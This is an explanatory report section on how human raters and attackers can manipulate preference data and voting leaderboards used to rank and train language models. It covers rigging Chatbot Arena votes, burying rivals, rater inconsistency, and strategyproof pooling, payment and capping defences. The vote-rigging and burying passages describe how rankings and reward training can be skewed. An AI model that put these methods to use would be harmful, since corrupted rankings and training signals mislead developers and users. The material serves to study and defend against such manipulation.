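*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates how many dishonest votes an attacker would need to raise a model's rank, using an offline simulation based on past data. Hiding the models' names gave little protection, because an attacker could tell which model had written a response more than 95% of the time. The table shows how many dishonest votes moved each of four models to first place, and the last column compares that number with the votes the model already had.

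| Model | Starting rank | Dishonest votes needed | Share of existing votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2 | 696 | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3 | 1,668 | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 1,880 | 9.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 3,127 | 6.6% |

Although these shares are small, an attacker would have had to go through between 45,000 and 206,000 comparisons, because the model they want to promote appears in few of them. The researchers worked with Chatbot Arena on stronger defences, including a login requirement. As of January 2025, its operators knew of no real attempt to manipulate the rankings. A forum user has since claimed to have rigged votes and made at least $10,000 from bets, but this is only an anecdote.

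An attacker can raise a model's rank without waiting for that model to appear in a comparison. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) ran simulations on about 1.7 million past votes for 129 models and found that a few hundred dishonest votes could raise a model's rank if the attacker also voted on comparisons between other models. All the scores are fitted together, so any vote can affect any model's position. Burying works for the same reason, since a false judgement about A and C changes B's lead over A.

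Rankings can be even more fragile when the top scores are close. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) reports that removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes put a different version of GPT-4 in first place. In another dataset, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. These are worst cases because the researchers searched for the most influential votes after the fact. They also removed votes rather than casting false ones.

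A change of leader is also a poor guide to the effect on training, because fine-tuning treats two responses with almost the same reward almost alike, whichever is ahead. The larger shifts in the two simulations are more relevant. However, developers can choose their paid raters and limit how many pairs each one judges, whereas anyone can vote on an open website. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a chatbot's users are closer to the leaderboard case, because an attacker only needs accounts.

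None of these studies observed paid raters voting strategically. Kleine Buening and colleagues worry that raters might misreport to promote their own political narratives, and *Aggregation* lists strategic judgements as one reason labels may not match preferences. But many paid raters may care little about how a model answers, and a rater who fears losing work for disagreeing with others has a reason to report what they think the majority prefers instead of promoting their own view.

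### Errors that look like strategy

Ordinary inconsistency is much better documented than deliberate misreporting. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which the same person had judged nearly the same thing twice. They used PRISM, in which people score chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful prompts are, both on scales of about 100 points. The person's two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the matching pairs from PRISM and 36% of those from PluriHarms.

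Some of the contradictions are hard to explain as changes of opinion. One rater scored the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two wordings of the same dangerous request. The researchers examined 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had scored an identical exchange differently. They judged that 57% of these reflected no real preference and another 32% reflected preferences formed on the spot.

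In PluriHarms, such errors leaned in one direction, so they would not tend to cancel out in a large group as random errors do. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases.

That effect is large, and it didn't require any rater to be dishonest. The filtered result isn't necessarily closer to what people value. A rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which may explain part of the link between consistency and high harm scores. Filtering could then remove people with more permissive views along with careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering leads to better reward models.

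The loss function treats a mistaken label the same as a strategic one. In the running example, if one of B's supporters clicks on C instead of A by mistake, the probability of B rises from 5% to 50%, just as it does when that rater buries A on purpose. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by defining a strategic rater as someone who answers throughout as if they had a different reward, rather than someone who flips individual labels.

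A strategic rater who always reports B, C, A could pass a consistency check, and under averaging that consistency may give their rewards a larger scale. A check for unusual answers might work better here, because everyone else prefers A to C. But it would also flag a rater who honestly prefers a refusal to a balanced answer.

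## Can pooling be made resistant to strategic raters, and at what price?

Developers could choose a strategyproof training method, meaning one under which no rater can gain by lying. Random dictatorship is one example. But Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, the average utility under any strategyproof method can fall to 1/k of the best achievable level in the worst case.

### Why strategyproof methods miss compromises

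The proof turns an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes a response with a feature that no other response has, so raters can rank the responses in any order. Each rater values their favourite at 1, their second choice at slightly less than 1, and the rest at close to 0. If a training method were strategyproof and always beat the 1/k limit, it would also work as a strategyproof voting rule.

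By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, that rule must either be a dictatorship or allow only two responses to win, and both kinds can do very badly. Suppose every rater except the dictator ranks the dictator's favourite last and the dictator's second choice first. The second choice can then have a total value of nearly k, while the favourite has a total of about 1. A rule that allows only two responses to win does badly when every rater prefers a third.

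Choosing the dictator at random doesn't help, because strategyproofness loses the most value when a compromise matters most. Suppose five raters each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all five value the same compromise at 0.99. Random dictatorship never chooses the compromise, so raters get about 0.2 on average instead of 0.99. Borda count would choose it because all five raters rank it second, and approval voting would choose it if everyone approved their top two.

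In the running example, random dictatorship picks A 40% of the time and B 60%. It achieves 78% of the best possible average utility if B's three supporters value A at 0.9, and 91% if they value A at 0.1. Both are far above the worst case for five raters, which is 20%.

### Taking a median for each feature

The limit applies when raters may hold any preferences over a list of responses. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid it by assuming that each response has d known features and that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of them. They propose a learner called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE (maximum likelihood estimate) is the set of weights that makes a rater's observed choices most probable.

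Developers first use the Bradley–Terry model to fit a separate set of weights to each rater's comparisons. They then define a region around each estimate containing the weights that remain plausible given the data. For each feature, they take the median weight across raters. Since each rater's weights are uncertain, this gives a set of plausible medians. Finally, they score every possible language model by its average reward under the median least favourable to it, and choose the model with the highest score. This caution keeps the method from relying on features whose weights the comparisons leave very uncertain.

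Suppose one feature measures how firmly a response takes a side. The two raters who favour A give it a weight of −3, and the three who favour B give it a weight of 1. The median is 1, so the learner makes responses as firm as possible. If one of A's supporters reports −300 instead of −3, the median is still 1. If one of B's supporters reports a negative weight, the median becomes negative and that rater gets the opposite of what they want. Only the sign of the median matters here, so the method amounts to a majority vote on the direction of each feature, and exaggerating a weight doesn't change the result.

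This argument requires that a model can combine any level of one feature with any level of the others. Real responses rarely allow this. For example, a response can't be both very short and very thorough. When features trade off, raters can again gain by lying. Suppose the only responses are x, with 0.5 of each feature, and y, with 0.75 of the first and none of the second.

| | Weight on first feature | Weight on second feature |
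|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Rater 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rater 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Under the median weights, x wins by 0.45 to 0.375. Rater 1 slightly prefers y, valuing it at 0.75 and x at 0.70. If rater 1 reports a weight of 0 on the second feature, that feature's median weight falls to 0 and y wins by 0.375 to 0.25.

Even with the assumption, the learner is only approximately strategyproof, because developers see a limited number of comparisons instead of the weights themselves. If a rater's preference is weak, chance errors may give its estimated weight the wrong sign, so the rater has some reason to exaggerate it. With n comparisons from each rater, the most a rater can gain by misreporting is roughly proportional to

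κ × √(d / n),

where κ is large if the rater's comparisons reveal little about some feature that a possible model might use. Results of this kind usually need data that cover only the best model. Here the data must cover every model that a lie could lead to.

The second guarantee concerns average utility. The shortfall from the best model is at most roughly

√(d / k) + k × √(d / n),

leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the data cover the best model. The same bound holds when raters exaggerate in their true direction, since that only protects the sign of their weights from chance errors.

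These guarantees are too loose to be of much use for datasets of a realistic size. With 1,000 raters and 15 features, getting the second term down to 0.1 would take about 1.5 billion comparisons from each rater, and CoVal raters supplied at most 120 each. The true requirement is probably far smaller, because the proof adds up the errors in all the raters' weights, while a median can't move further than the largest single error. Kleine Buening and colleagues support the learner with proofs but did not test it on a language model.

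More data may not help if preferences are lopsided. The first term shrinks only if the median approaches the average as more raters join, which happens when preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. In the college admissions example, the median effect of mentioning the Pell Grant is −1 and the average is 3.2, however many customers take part. The learner would therefore leave the grant out, just as majority rule does. It ignores the size of each rater's weight, which protects against exaggeration but also disregards strong preferences that reflect real need.

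### Voting on one pair at a time

Under certain conditions, ordinary pooled training is already strategyproof. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, by Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), considers a model that repeatedly chooses between two options, such as two patients who need the same kidney. The model picks each option with the probability given by its Bradley–Terry rewards. If it chooses among the same mix of pairs as in training, and raters' labels contain no noise, no rater can gain by lying.

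If each rater also supplies the same share of the labels on every pair, the result is equivalent to random dictatorship. Each person's average utility is the same as it would be if developers picked a rater at random for each choice and let that rater decide. A single model that varies its answers at random can reproduce these effects, or come as close to them as developers like, without an actual lottery.

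This follows from the equation in the Borda proof, which sets predicted average win rates equal to actual ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues extend the equation to rewards computed from features. In the running example, if the model faces the three possible pairs equally often, it gives A in 7/15 of its answers, B in 6/15 and C in 2/15, which are their shares of the Borda points.

| How the model answers | B's supporters | A | B | C |
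|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses within each pair | All honest | 47% | 40% | 13% |
| Chooses within each pair | One buries A | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Chooses among all three, β = 0.1 | All honest | 95% | 5% | Almost 0 |
| Chooses among all three, β = 0.1 | One buries A | 50% | 50% | 0.01% |

When the model chooses within pairs, a rater who falsely ranks A below C only makes the model give C more often in place of A. This leaves the rater worse off and doesn't make the model give B more often. A false label on any other pair also hurts the rater, because it shifts the model's choice on that pair towards the response the rater likes less.

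When the model chooses among all three responses, the same lie helps B by lowering A's reward. The rater also risks little by lying, because the model almost never has to choose between A and C alone.

This explanation of why burying returns is an inference from the two papers. Wojtowicz and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and Kleine Buening and colleagues' to noise in the labels. But noise can't explain burying, because raters in the example bury A with perfectly consistent labels.

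Noise creates a separate incentive to exaggerate. As with averaging, raters gain by choosing more consistently than they honestly would, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that exaggerating more always benefits the rater. If everyone exaggerates as much as possible, the noise disappears and the outcome is random dictatorship. The model is then safe from further manipulation, but the labels no longer reflect how strongly people feel.

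The conditions suit kidney allocation better than chatbots. A language model can write countless different responses rather than choosing between two finished ones, and developers usually optimise it strongly towards those with the highest reward. They could instead make the probability of each response proportional to its Borda points, which would remove the incentive to bury. But in the running example, the model would then decline to answer 13% of the time, even though all five raters prefer A to a refusal.

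### What random dictatorship costs on real data

Wojtowicz and colleagues measure how much a method improves on choosing at random. Random dictatorship, which follows a rater drawn by lot, may not improve on this at all. Suppose two raters disagree strongly about politics, but both mildly prefer clear writing. On one prompt the left-leaning response is clearer, and on another the right-leaning one is. Each rater always picks their own side's response, so random dictatorship selects each response half the time, the same as choosing at random. Always picking the clearer response would have been better for both raters overall, but their choices don't reveal that they care about clarity.

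Losses were smaller on real preferences. The researchers used choices about donated kidneys, food donations from the charity 412 Food Rescue, and the trolley problems in the Moral Machine experiment. They also used Community Alignment, a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot responses, keeping only the 2,387 raters with at least 20 judgements. The table compares the average share of people in the majority on a choice with the share of the best possible gain that random dictatorship achieved.

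| Dataset | People on the larger side | Share of the best possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | 70.5% | 58.2% |
| 412 Food Rescue | 76.0% | 69.0% |
| Community Alignment | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| Kidney allocation | 83.0% | 84.3% |

Random dictatorship gives up less of the possible gain when people agree more. On Community Alignment it achieves about three-quarters of that gain, far more than one would expect from the worst case. On all four datasets, it also spreads the benefits more evenly than the other methods tested when people choose consistently, although some people are still worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

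The researchers estimated the utilities behind these figures by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices. Raters who choose more consistently get larger estimated utilities, so the best possible gain partly reflects consistency rather than need. The estimates are also imprecise. On Moral Machine, they correctly predicted only 60% of held-out choices, compared with 50% for guessing, so some of the apparent disagreement may be estimation error.

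The comparison also assumes that raters report honestly. A method that maximises reported utility would achieve the full gain only if nobody lied. If raters did lie, random dictatorship might do better, but the study doesn't test this.

### Paying raters to tell the truth

Payments can make some lies unprofitable. The best-known scheme is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each participant for the loss their report causes everyone else. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe several attempts to adapt such payments to language models, including one by Sun and colleagues (2024) for fine-tuning with several reward models and one by Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) for online advertising.

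With the values used earlier to compare pooling and averaging, B beats A by 3 to 2.3, but one of A's two supporters could make A win by reporting 1.8 times their true values. VCG would charge that rater 1.7, because the other four raters get a total value of 3 from B and only 1.3 from A. The rater values A at 1 and B at 0, so the lie would leave them 0.7 worse off.

Honest raters may also have to pay. If any one of B's three supporters were absent, A would win and the other four raters would get a total of 2.2 instead of 2, so each supporter pays 0.2. Developers could deduct these charges from a fixed fee without changing the incentives.

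VCG fails when raters collude. If both of A's supporters triple their reported values, A wins by 6.3 to 3. With either one removed, A would still win by 3.3 to 3, so neither changes the result alone and neither pays.

Developers would also have to estimate each rater's effect on the others, which is hard with little data. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated these effects twice, each time from a different half of each person's choices. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.90 on the kidney data, where people made about 480 choices each, but only 0.39 on Community Alignment, where they made about 57. Adding up a rater's effects on everyone else might average out some of the error, but many charges could still be wrong.

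VCG also assumes that raters can put a price on how a model answers, and that money matters equally to all of them. These assumptions are more reasonable for advertisers than for people with political or moral concerns. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, so they designed a learner that doesn't use them.

Another approach is to pay for reports that seem honest. Paying raters for agreeing with each other won't work. In the running example, three of the other four raters prefer B to A, so a supporter of A would earn more by claiming to prefer B. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* discusses two more careful schemes for subjective judgements. Peer prediction pays a rater for how much their report helps predict another rater's. The Bayesian truth serum asks raters for their own answer and a guess at how common each answer will be, then pays more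 for answers that prove more common than people guessed. In theory this rewards honesty, because people who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than others do.

These schemes assume that raters care mainly about the payment they offer. This may be true in a large group, where each rater has so little influence on the model that even a small payment could matter more to them. The assumption would fail if a company or political group paid a rater more to lie.

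Both schemes also need raters to have a real preference to report, because paying them to be honest can't give them one. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether raters have real preferences before deciding how to combine their judgements.

### Weighting raters by their record

Developers already select raters by track record. When OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, it generally turned down candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). This is a reasonable test of care on questions with a right answer, but on contested questions it favours people who share the researchers' views. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

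Such tests are harder to run on anonymous chatbot users. *Users as Annotators* (2025) suggests showing them responses from two models when developers already know which model is better. A user who tends to prefer the better model's responses is probably paying attention. But a strategic user could judge these comparisons honestly and lie only on the topics they care about.

Hao and Duan (2024) adjust each rater's weight as feedback arrives, so the most accurate rater gradually gains influence, which gives raters a reason to be truthful. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that the method assumes raters want to influence the estimated reward, when they are more likely to care about what the final model does. Accuracy is also hard to define for questions such as whether a model should take a side on universal basic income.

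Weights that depend on raters' reports can create new incentives to lie. The proof that random dictatorship is strategyproof assumes that developers fix each rater's weight before reports come in. If agreeing with the majority increases a rater's weight, a rater with unusual views may hide those views on prompts they care little about, then use the extra weight on prompts they care about more.

### Limiting what each rater can see or change

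A simpler safeguard is to assign pairs at random and show each rater only one pair per prompt. In the running example, a rater who sees only A and C may not know that B exists, so they have no obvious reason to lie about which of the two they prefer. The closest evidence that this works is that simulated attackers on Chatbot Arena had to go through many comparisons.

Random assignment protects much less against a large group that knows or guesses the alternatives. Suppose many raters hold views in the same proportions as the five in the example. Only a third of them see A and C, but 60% of that third support B. If all of these B supporters lie, A's win rate against C falls to 40%, the same as when everyone ranks all three responses. With random assignment, developers also lose the extra comparisons that a full ranking provides.

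Keeping the pooling rule secret offers weaker protection. Raters don't need to know the loss function to think of ranking a strong rival last, and researchers have already published how ordinary training combines preferences. On Chatbot Arena, hiding the models' names barely slowed the simulated attackers. Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to check whether the rule is fair. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* takes the more cautious view that raters who understand the rule will act strategically, and that developers should design the incentives, sampling and pooling with this in mind.

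Capping each rater's influence is useful whether or not anyone lies. Developers can limit how many pairs each person judges and, if they average separate reward models, put everyone's rewards on the same scale. A common scale would have prevented the damage that a single strategic rater did in the earlier example. Caps don't protect against many raters lying in the same direction or one person opening several accounts.

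Wojtowicz and colleagues describe another kind of cap, which limits how much the rest of the group may lose from accommodating any one rater. They also describe a guaranteed minimum utility for every rater, which gives extra weight to those who would otherwise fall below it. On Community Alignment, protecting a few such raters accounted for most of the loss to everyone else. Both rules rely on reported preferences, and the researchers don't claim that either is strategyproof. The guaranteed minimum could give raters a reason to pretend to be badly off, as with the max-min method.

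Developers can also use training methods that tolerate some false labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention several that assume an attacker controls only a small fraction of the data. That assumption fits a case where a few raters are malicious and the many others are honest, but not one where most raters have a small incentive to lie.

Majority labels protect better against strategic raters when each prompt has only two responses. A two-way majority vote is strategyproof, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that deciding every pair by majority is too, if the model later faces the same pairs. This protection is lost when the model must choose among three or more responses, because majority labels lead to the Copeland rule, and raters can create a cycle by ranking a rival lower than they really would. Majority labels also give the losing side less influence. On a pair that splits 60–40,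 a majority vote never follows the minority, whereas random dictatorship does so 40% of the time.
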